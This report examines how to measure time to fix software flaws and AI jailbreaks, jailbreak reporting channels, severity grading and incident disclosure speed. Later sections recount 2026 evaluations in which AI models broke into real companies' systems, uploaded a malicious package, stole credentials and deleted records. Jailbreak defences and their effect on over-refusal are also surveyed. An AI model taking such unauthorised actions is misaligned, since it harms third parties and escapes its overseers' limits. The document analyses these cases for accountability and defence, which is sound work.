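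### Why unfixed reports must count

Suppose a firm receives ten reports on the same day. It fixes four of them after 5, 7, 10 and 12 days, and the other six are still open at day 60. The median for the four fixed reports is 8.5 days, which looks excellent. The true median for all ten is more than 60 days, because it lies halfway between the fifth and sixth fastest fix times, and the firm has fixed only four reports.

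Leaving out open reports also rewards the firm for not fixing flaws that have been open a long time. If it fixed a fifth flaw on day 61, the median time to fix across its fixed reports would rise from 8.5 days to 10.

The standard remedy is survival analysis, a set of statistical methods developed for studies that end before every patient has died. They also work when a study ends before the firm has fixed every flaw. The usual method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, tracks the share of reports still open. Each fix multiplies that share by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of open reports under observation just before the fix. In the example, the share falls to 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7, or 60%. Because it never reaches one half, the median time to fix is known only to exceed 60 days.

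The method is more useful when reports arrive at different times. A report that arrived last week counts as open for seven days and then drops out of the calculation, so the firm gets neither credit for it nor blame for not having fixed it yet. This works only if newer reports are about as hard to fix as older ones. Reports that a firm declines to fix need a separate count, or the firm could improve its figures by rejecting the difficult ones.

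Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, shows how large the effect can be. On 3 November 2026, it listed 57 closed reports from that year and 50 open ones. The median for the closed reports was 42 days, while the Kaplan–Meier median for all 107 is about 71 days. Six of the open reports had passed their 90-day deadline, and the oldest had been open for 231 days. Five of the six concerned Google's own Android system and Pixel phones, so a comparison based only on fixed flaws would have left out Google's worst results.

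These 71 days are not an industry average. Apple had received 33 of the 50 open reports, many on the same day and about the same image-processing code, so a single delay at Apple could change the figure a lot. The list also contains little data on installation, since Project Zero knew the date a fix first reached a user's device for only 11 of the 57 closed reports.

### What the records show

Most of the data on fix times comes from coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately and publish it once it is fixed or a set deadline passes. Google Project Zero gives vendors 90 days, plus 14 more if a fix is nearly ready. If attackers are already using the flaw, the initial deadline is seven days. The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days.

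Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of the Zero Day Initiative's 14,738 advisories, spread across the quarters in which they were published. For flaws with a fix, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Vendors have not become noticeably faster or slower at dealing with vulnerabilities, even though AI has made them much easier to find. The latest quarter had the highest median, at 148 days, but it covers only six weeks and 28 flaws. Since the sample leaves out flaws without a fix, the true medians are probably higher.

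The medians lie just below the 120-day limit, which suggests that many vendors work to the deadline. Gorenc (2022), who announced the Zero Day Initiative's new timelines in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, gives some support for this, writing that the cut from 180 days to 120 helped to reduce vendors' time to fix. If vendors do work to the deadline, a firm's figure partly reflects who reported its flaws, and a scorecard can fairly compare two firms only on reports with the same deadline.

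Schoen's comparison of vendors, which covers 2019 to 2021, meets that standard. Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its 90-day deadline. Vendors fixed 351, declined to fix 14 and left 11 open. The average time to fix was 25 days for Linux, 44 for Google, 69 for Apple, 83 for Microsoft and 109 for Oracle, though Oracle's figure is based on only seven flaws. The averages again include only fixed flaws, but this matters much less than in the invented case because vendors fixed 93% of them. Schoen warned that vendors may treat Project Zero's reports as more urgent than others because they know it will publish. The comparison is now old, but its design is the closest thing to a model for a scorecard of AI developers because it uses a single reporter, one deadline and a public record of each flaw.

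A newer study, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), also measures part of the period in which a vendor knows about a flaw and the public does not. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US firms early access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own and open-source software. The study compared 13 of these firms with 267 Chinese firms that could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms.

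Mosk measured the hidden period using CVE numbers, which identify flaws in an international catalogue. A vendor or another authorised body typically reserves a number when it accepts a report or confirms a flaw, and publishes the record later, usually with a fix. The vendor kept the flaw hidden for at least the number of days between those two dates, which anyone can calculate from public records.

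The median hidden period for the Glasswing firms fell from 75 days to 22 after they got the model, but this may not mean they fixed flaws faster. Their own teams were finding about eight times as many flaws as before, and a vendor that finds a flaw itself may not reserve a number until the fix is ready. The hidden period would then be short however long the repair took. The measure also misses flaws that never get a number, and Guan complains that Anthropic didn't assign one to the flaw he reported.

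Mosk measured the speed of fixing using 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to various vendors. The Glasswing firms did not slow down relative to the others, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. This data, too, covers only flaws that somebody had fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while the extra disclosures that Mosk measured come to about 470 a month, so a large backlog could be building up that the data does not show.

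### Which excuses survive sorting by severity?

Vendors that are slow to fix flaws often say they need to test their patches. Speed does trade off against quality, since a hasty patch can break customers' systems or fail to remove the flaw. Gorenc complained in 2022 that patch quality was falling and that customers were paying to install the same repair twice. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, however, only 3% of automated security updates to software components broke the program that used them.

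A firm can reasonably hold the fix for a minor flaw until the next regular release so that it has time to test it. Testing doesn't justify leaving a critical flaw open for months, because the firm can switch off the affected feature while it tests the full repair. Even when a vendor's first patch has failed, the Zero Day Initiative allows more time for less serious flaws. It gives the vendor 90 days for most flaws, 60 for serious ones if the first patch offers some protection, and 30 for critical ones that attackers are using or about to use.

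A related excuse, a fixed release schedule, cannot explain Microsoft's average of 83 days, because a monthly schedule adds about a month at most. Schoen suspected that Microsoft was slow partly because it releases most security updates once a month. Project Zero's current list includes two Windows flaws that Microsoft fixed in 8 and 19 days, both in time for a monthly release.

A newer excuse is the volume of reports. In *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, Walton (2026) quotes the open-source maintainer Jeremy Stanley describing "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using AI to look for flaws. His description fits the count by Lbath and colleagues, who found 89,749 published CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025.

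Maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, can't keep up with the flaws reported to them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and, as far as Anthropic knew, patched 629, about 12% of all those reported. Some of the reports were only days old, so the final share will be higher. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed between 5% and 26% of the reports in each programme that sent them in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% in programmes that selected their reports carefully. The programmes differ in what they target and how severe the flaws are, so bulk sending may not explain the whole gap. Fix rates were also low before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, since the 26% figure comes from an automated tool that sent reports between 2019 and 2023.

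Sorting by severity weakens this excuse but doesn't remove it. A firm with too many reports can deal with the dangerous ones first, but there are now many more of those. The share of CVE records rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. A volunteer who has a day job and twenty critical reports to handle still has a good excuse for being slow.

A large AI developer can hire people to fix flaws, and it sells models that can help. Walton quotes Anthropic's advice that such models can check reports, remove duplicates and draft patches, though he adds that a project needs very thorough tests before it relies on them. The big vendors in Mosk's study also handled far more flaws without visibly slowing down. Lbath and colleagues found that Chrome's median time to fix flaws reported by outsiders was 36 to 45 days in 2026, down from 50 days in 2020 to 2023. When a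 report credited an AI system, Chrome fixed the flaw in only 16 to 26 days.

Anthropic treats the excuse in much the same way when it finds flaws in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to trying to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. That commitment doesn't cover flaws that attackers are already using, which Anthropic aims to publish after seven days. For reports from January 2027 onwards, it plans to cut its normal deadline from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, with a possible two-week extension. These deadlines don't apply to flaws that outsiders report in Anthropic's own products, but a company that expects a volunteer to fix a critical flaw in about a month would struggle to explain why it needs longer itself.

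## Can flaws in AI models be timed in the same way?

An ordinary software flaw counts as fixed on the day the vendor releases a version without it. Jailbreaks rarely have such a clear date. A developer that learns of one usually trains the model, or a filter in front of it, to recognise the attack, which then works less often but still succeeds sometimes. Blocking a jailbreak 99.99% of the time would be an excellent result, but Alderson, a software blogger, points out that nobody would consider a common database flaw fixed if the fix worked only that often.

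Software fixes can fail too, but the vendor can usually try again and fix the bug completely. Nobody knows how to make a model completely immune to jailbreaks, and stricter safeguards tend to block more harmless requests, so a developer has to decide how strict to make them. This is a real tradeoff, and it gives a slow firm an excuse it wouldn't have for an ordinary bug.

### The Fable 5 repair

Few jailbreak repairs have public dates, but one from June 2026 does. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards against hacking, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model from all users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine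 coding. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Anthropic doesn't say when it received Amazon's report, so the time from report to fix is unknown. Counting from the model's release, the jailbreak was fixed after 3 days if withdrawing the model counts as a fix, or after 22 days if only its return with a better classifier counts. If a fix also has to leave harmless requests alone, Anthropic hadn't finished by 1 July, because it was still promising to reduce the false alarms.

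There may not have been much to fix. In one case, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to write code that exploited a vulnerability, but Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same. US officials took the report far more seriously. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS while the model was offline, describes the severity as still contested.

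### Do fixes cover more than the reported examples?

A developer could block only the exact prompts in a report and mark the flaw as fixed. *Patcher* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors (hidden triggers that attackers plant in a model during training), warns that fixes based on further training typically overfit to the one reported example, so the trigger still works in other contexts. Most jailbreaks don't involve a planted trigger, but a narrow fix for them can fail in the same way.

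In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a few examples are enough for a broader fix. They took six families of attack and gave each defence as few as one successful attack per family. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks for each family, which they used to train the filter that screens users' requests. They tested the filter on new attacks from the same families and on altered versions unlike any it had seen.

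The best defence cut the success rate more than 240-fold on the familiar attacks and more than 15-fold on the altered ones. Most of the benefit depended on the generated attacks. When the team trained the filter only on the original examples, about 12% of attacks across both sets succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it used the full number of generated attacks. The team set the filter's threshold to keep refusals of ordinary requests near their original level, so the improvement didn't come simply from refusing more requests overall.

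This suggests that one good report is often enough to protect a model against close variants of an attack. But the researchers chose the variants themselves, and they warn that attackers who learned how the defence worked might design attacks to evade it. They also point out that a quick repair does little good if a single harmful answer can do serious damage.

Later work suggests that protection weakens over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of data from 2023 and ran it on the months that followed. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, as people came up with new ones. Retraining the detector every week on its own judgments cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms held at 0.1% of harmless prompts. This works because most attacks change gradually, and the team expects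 it to fail against a completely new kind.

### What fixes do to harmless requests

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured the damage that fixes do to harmless requests resembling the jailbreak. They collected 50 prompts for each model that had actually drawn a harmful answer from it. For each prompt, a language model wrote 19 variants with the same harmful aim and 10 harmless prompts that shared the original's structure or its alarming words. The team then tried four repair methods, all of which adjust a model's internal activity while it runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the results were:

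| Repair method | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts answered | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |

Three of the methods blocked about 88% of the harmful prompts, so they would score the same if only blocked attacks counted. But the model answered fewer than half of the similar harmless prompts with AST, and nearly three quarters with AlphaSteer. The general knowledge test can miss this kind of damage. CAST hardly changed the test score, yet it raised the model's refusal rate on similar harmless prompts from 3% to 29%.

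Llama already refused 31% of the harmful prompts before any repair (top row), because many of the reworded versions didn't work on it. A developer that reported only the refusal rate after its fix would be taking credit for these refusals.

A fix can make a model refuse many more harmful prompts while still answering most harmless ones. On a small Qwen model, AlphaSteer raised refusals of harmful prompts from 40% to 92.5%, and the model still answered 94% of similar harmless prompts. Commercial developers use larger models and different defences, so these percentages don't apply to them. But the result does show that a firm can't defend a fix that blocks many harmless prompts just by saying that every fix has side effects.

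### What "fixed" could mean

On this evidence, a scorecard could count a jailbreak as fixed from the first date on which both of these hold:

- Fresh variants of the attack, written by someone other than the developer, succeed less often than a level set in advance, such as 1%.
- The model refuses no more harmless requests than it did before the fix, either in ordinary use or among requests that resemble the attack.

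Someone should repeat the test a few months later, since protection can fade.

Checking the first condition takes a large test. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes an add-on that cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one model from 100% to 0%, but only for the attacks and behaviours tested. If a tester tries 20 variants and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that it is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 variants with no successes. The variants also have to resemble what real attackers would try.

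A 1% success rate may also be too high for the most dangerous requests. At that rate, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The level should therefore be lower for more serious jailbreaks, and a scorecard should specify how many attempts it allows.

The second condition has a precedent in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which compares defences after setting each to refuse 0.1% of a large sample of real conversations. The PatchBench results show why such a sample isn't enough, since few ordinary conversations resemble a jailbreak.

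Holding the refusal rate for harmless requests constant removes most of the tradeoff excuse, because a firm can no longer defend a filter that misses harmful requests as more useful, or an overcautious one as safer. Overcaution is sometimes justified, though, as in an emergency, when blocking too much right away is better than waiting a month for a more precise filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company knowingly accepted many false alarms on biology questions because misuse in that field could be catastrophic.

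A scorecard can allow for this by reporting both the date the attack stopped working reliably and the date refusals of harmless requests returned to their old level. For the Fable 5 jailbreak, the first date might be 1 July, although Anthropic's figure of over 99% covers the reported technique, not new variants. Anthropic hasn't given the second date.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as a variant, and neither the developer nor the researcher should decide this alone. If a researcher gets past the new filter with a modified attack, the developer will want to call it a new flaw, timed separately, while the researcher will say the first fix failed.

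### Where can a researcher report a jailbreak?

Even a good definition is useless without the date of the report, and many companies have no place to send one. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 64% had some channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but only 18% explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. They sorted the companies into three profiles:

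| Profile | Companies | Approach to flaws in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | Say which AI flaws they accept, or offer a separate channel for them |
| Silent | 115 | Take vulnerability reports but don't mention AI flaws |
| Restrictive | 103 | Have no reporting channel (96) or reject reports about AI (7) |

Policies were less likely to accept reports of jailbreaks than of most other AI flaws. Only three of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them. About two thirds of the policies that covered AI gave a timeline for responding to reports, which is different from a timeline for fixing the flaws.

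These numbers make the situation look somewhat worse than it is. Only 8% of the companies that provide models had no channel, and many of the other companies in the study build on another company's model, so they couldn't repair a jailbreak in it. A company may also repair AI flaws that its policy doesn't mention, as the coding company Cursor has done. The study had no access to private programmes, and its data end in August 2025.

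A year later, the largest developers still had serious gaps, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper has found jailbreaks in several leading models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments. Both would benefit from easier reporting, but much of their evidence comes from the companies' published rules, which anyone can check.

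They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, researchers had to apply to a bug bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already resolved, unless it consents to disclosure. OpenAI's covers all prompts, findings and communications. It is unclear whether a researcher who signs either agreement may warn another company that the same attack works on its model.

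These agreements serve a good purpose, because publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed could help someone build a weapon. But the dates of the report and the fix don't help an attacker once the fix works. Currently, the researchers who report jailbreaks can't even credit a firm for fixing them quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the agreements keep covering full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period. That would be enough to calculate time to fix.

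Other developers may not respond to a report at all. xAI's bug bounty excludes problems with its models, so the company directs people who find them to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a report of a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. When the essay came out in August 2026, Barton-Cooper had received only an automatic reply. xAI may have fixed the flaw without telling anyone, but an outsider would have to count the report as open for at least nine months.

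Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence, because a written record of a known danger could help someone who sues the developer. They don't show that this happened at xAI. If it did, the company would have a motive for ignoring reports that it could hardly defend in public.

#### Google's objection

Google has a more principled reason for leaving jailbreaks out of its reward programme. It says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and that people should report them through its products' feedback tools. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that rewards are not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google adds in its policies that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that eliminating jailbreaks may be infeasible.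 Piao and colleagues report that OpenAI has similarly argued that such flaws are not separate vulnerabilities it can fix directly.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples, and the results of Peng and colleagues support this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's two feedback tools. The first is a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content, but users get no acknowledgement and can't track their report. The second is a form for legal complaints, on which Google warns that it may take no action. Neither tool lets a researcher explain how a jailbreak works.

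Google probably can't eliminate jailbreaks, so a metric shouldn't require it to, but a metric can still measure how quickly the company makes a particular attack rare. The difficulty of eliminating jailbreaks also doesn't explain why Google has no inbox for reports, since a company can accept reports without paying for them or promising a complete fix. The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is reasonable for a rude joke, but not for instructions that help someone attack other people.

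### Who grades the severity?

Anthropic has shown that a more open programme is possible. After the Fable 5 episode, it began accepting reports of cyber jailbreaks through the bug bounty platform HackerOne. It pays nothing for them, but anyone can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same attack to other developers. The programme covers only one model and one kind of harm, but other developers can now be compared with Anthropic and will find it harder to call open reporting impractical.

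Developers usually decide for themselves how serious a jailbreak is, often with criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a top-severity flaw at one company might barely interest another. This matters when measuring time to fix, because a firm could move an embarrassing case into a category with a longer deadline. A firm that advertises strong safeguards also has an incentive to play down a successful attack.

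Anthropic is drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. As Anthropic describes it, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A score depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
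- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily other people can find it.

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level, which a grader may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. The jailbreak in the Amazon report would probably get that rating, going by Anthropic's account of the report. That may be right, but Anthropic had a stake in where the threshold was set, because it had just lost its newest model for almost three weeks over a flaw it considered minor.

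The score also depends on when someone calculates it. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. This would have been serious at the time, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour scores zero. If a developer took a year to fix a jailbreak, the severity score could therefore fall without any action by the developer. A scorecard should use the severity on the date the jailbreak was reported, and raise it if the danger grows.

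The scale doesn't yet come with deadlines. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak at the most severe level, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid. But it sets no deadline for completing the fix, and no timeline for jailbreaks at lower levels.

CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, receive reports, reproduce the attacks, test them on other companies' models and judge their severity. Its criteria overlap heavily with Anthropic's, so a common scale seems achievable, though agreeing on who applies it will be harder. Government graders would have no product to protect, but the government was a party to the dispute about severity in June.

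### One report for several developers

Many jailbreaks work on more than one company's model, yet companies rarely pass reports on to each other. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. A researcher might need a day or more to fill in forms for a dozen organisations.

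The team built an open-source tool, also called FLARE-AI, that turns one set of answers, only six of them required, into a standard report for every affected developer. The project follows a proposal that Longpre and Appel (2025) announced on behalf of 34 researchers in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Myers's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* also describes early talks about piloting a centre to coordinate disclosure.

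The tool could be especially useful for comparing developers. If several firms receive the same jailbreak from the same person on the same day, none can say that its report was harder to fix or arrived later. A similar design made Google Project Zero's comparison of software vendors fair. Some models would still start out more vulnerable than others, so testers would have to measure each one before and after its fix.

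FLARE-AI can't yet be used to time flaws in AI models this way. When it came out in July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It can send reports to the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* says that the center's staff will review reports, arrange disclosure with the affected companies where warranted, and can issue CVE numbers. If jailbreaks regularly received these numbers, outsiders could estimate how long each one stayed hidden, as Mosk did for ordinary software. They would still need a test to know whether the fix worked.

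Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and create an independent clearinghouse. It would accept jailbreaks all year, grade them by one public standard, notify every affected developer at once and delay publication for a limited period. It would then publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix. No organisation currently publishes such figures.

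A clearinghouse would have its own problems. It would hold working jailbreaks that criminals and governments would want to steal. The participating developers would also fund the rewards, which could make the clearinghouse reluctant to embarrass them. It couldn't force a developer to reply, but it could report publicly when one didn't.

### Models that nobody can recall

Everything so far assumes that the developer runs the model on its own servers. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, and Piet and colleagues point out that a developer can update a separate filter much more often. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the filter.

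Time to fix has no end date for downloaded copies, because the developer can't repair them. The developer can point to the benefits of openness, as Mistral does, but openness also means losing the ability to recall a model. The benefits may not justify that loss for a very capable model, but the lack of a fix doesn't show that the developer was negligent.

The excuse applies only to downloaded copies. DeepSeek also runs a chatbot on its own servers, where it can update filters like any other developer. A scorecard could therefore time fixes on each developer's own service and list downloadable copies separately as impossible to recall. For those copies, the developer's last chance to prevent harm is before it publishes the weights, so testing before release matters more than fixing flaws quickly afterwards.

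## Can the speed of incident disclosure be compared?

When an AI model has broken into someone's computers, repairing the model doesn't help the victim, who may not know about the break-in. Disclosure delay measures how long the developer takes to tell them once it knows. Unlike time to fix, this measure doesn't require a test, but companies often leave out the other dates needed to calculate it, and they disagree about which events deserve an announcement.

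### Three audiences and two starting points

A scorecard needs separate figures for how quickly a firm tells victims, regulators and the public, because a firm could tell its victims the next day and never tell the public. Victims need to hear first, so that they can change their passwords, look for damage and warn their own customers. They may also have legal duties that they can't meet until they know about the incident. EU data protection law, for example, normally requires an organisation to tell its regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. A regulator can ask whether other AI developers have the same problem. The public includes customers, researchers and rival developers, who may want to check their own systems.

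Disclosure time could be measured from when the incident happens or from when the developer discovers it. In January 2026, one of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. Anthropic found out in August and told the public on 9 September, more than seven months after the incident but 9 to 39 days after the discovery, depending on the day in August.

How long a firm takes to discover an incident mostly reflects how closely it watches its models. Any delay between discovery and announcement reflects how willing the firm is to admit what it saw, and is harder to excuse because a firm that knows about an incident can always report it. Measuring from the date of the incident would also penalise firms for searching their old logs, since every old incident they found would increase their average delay.

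Measuring from discovery has a weakness too, because the measurement never begins if a firm avoids looking for incidents. A scorecard should publish both intervals. It should also define discovery as the first day that the firm's staff or monitoring tools flagged the event or an outsider reported it. Otherwise, a firm could spend months "confirming" an incident and leave those months out of its reported disclosure time.

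### What the law requires

Governments have started to set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but mostly for reports to themselves.

| Rule | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour deadline an authority such as the police |
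| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after learning of a critical safety incident | The state, which is setting up an AI office in its Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" for a serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days after learning that the model was involved | The AI Office |

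Developers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code gives them 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Connecting a death to a model can take longer than connecting a cybersecurity breach to one, which may explain the longer deadline for deaths. The first report doesn't have to be complete. Signatories update it at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

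California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
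- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's law closely follows California's. Under their definition of an incident, a model could break into a dozen companies and steal data without triggering a report if nobody was hurt and the damage stayed well below a billion dollars.

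A public scorecard can get very little from these reports. California exempts them from its public records law. Its emergency office must publish a summary each year from 2027, but the summary will combine the incidents and leave out names. New York's office will also issue annual reports, but the law doesn't require it to publish individual filings. In the EU, the AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information that companies give them, and the Code doesn't require signatories to publish their incident reports. None of these rules requires developers to notify the people harmed by an incident.

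As with jailbreak reports, the dates of incident reports are much less sensitive than the details. A regulator could publish how many days each company took to report, or how many of its reports were late, without describing the incidents. Until a regulator does this, outsiders depend on what companies choose to disclose.

### How four companies came to have the same incident

In the summer of 2026, four developers learned within about a week that their models had broken into real systems during tests run by the same supplier. This makes it natural to compare how quickly they disclosed the incidents, much as Google Project Zero compares software vendors.

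The discovery began with a different incident, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. Its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI said it had been testing how well the models could hack, in an environment whose only network access was through a server for installing software packages. The models used several vulnerabilities, including a previously unknown flaw in the package server's software, to get into Hugging Face's systems, where they took the answers to the test. OpenAI reported that flaw to the software's maker and began investigating the break-in with Hugging Face.

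Anthropic then searched its own records of 141,006 test runs. It began on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved tests by Irregular, a security company that assesses unreleased models for AI developers. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

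In the most serious incident, the simulated target had the same name as a real company's website. The model couldn't reach the simulated target, so it attacked the real company, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second incident, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which leaked credentials that the model used to get further into a security company's infrastructure. In the third, the model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

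Anthropic told Irregular and the three victims on 27 July, though it could reach only two of the victims at first. Neither had noticed the break-in. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that the same thing had happened with one of OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI (2026). The model had exploited a real website that shared a domain name with a fictional target, then found and used credentials for operating the site. OpenAI published this on 4 August. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that Meta had confirmed a similar case that week.

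Six weeks later, on the evening of 18 September, US time, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May. In one case, the model guessed passwords until it got into a protected network. In the other two, it used login credentials it found in public software repositories. *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (Senjo, 2026) reported that Irregular had told Google in late July, and that Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked.

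*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after Google's announcement, Irregular confirmed that all four companies' breaches came from the same issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic is an exception, since it says it told Irregular. If Irregular first learned of the problem from Anthropic, it must have told the others between 27 and 31 July.

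| Developer | Incident | Developer knew | Victims told | Public told | Days from knowing to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April or later | 23–24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach | 30 July | 6–7 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August, day unknown | Yes, date unknown | 9 September | 9–39 |
| OpenAI | Unknown | 29 July | Yes, date unknown | 4 August | 6 |
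| Meta | Unknown | Late July, according to Irregular | Unknown | 3–7 August | About 3–11 |
| Google | May | Late July, according to Irregular | Unknown | 18 September | About 49–53 |

Only Anthropic gave a date for telling victims, and only for the first three incidents. Neither Anthropic's July account nor OpenAI's August one mentions a report to a regulator. A scorecard with columns for victims, regulators and the public could therefore be filled in with any confidence only for the public. Public disclosure also matters least to the people whose systems the models entered.

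The sequence also shows why public disclosure matters. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, which uncovered a misconfiguration that had also affected OpenAI. OpenAI learned of it eight days after its own disclosure. If OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Irregular might have kept running its tests with an open internet connection.

### Which reasons for waiting are good ones?

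A company that has just found an incident may not want to disclose it before investigating, because it doesn't yet know how bad the incident is. Anthropic's experience gives this excuse some support. Its July account described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September, after a longer study, Anthropic said it should have avoided such strong claims. It now thought the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. The September assessment also says, as the July account did not, that the model in the most serious case downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

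Anthropic says some of this happened because it wanted to disclose quickly. It relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search missed the set that contained the January incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

So speed does trade off against accuracy, but mostly in the explanation of an incident. In July, Anthropic correctly reported that its models had broken into three organisations, which was what the victims most needed to know. It could correct its analysis later, as the EU's Code expects companies to do. OpenAI also published while Irregular was still auditing its tests. An unfinished investigation justifies a short first statement in which the company admits what it doesn't know yet.

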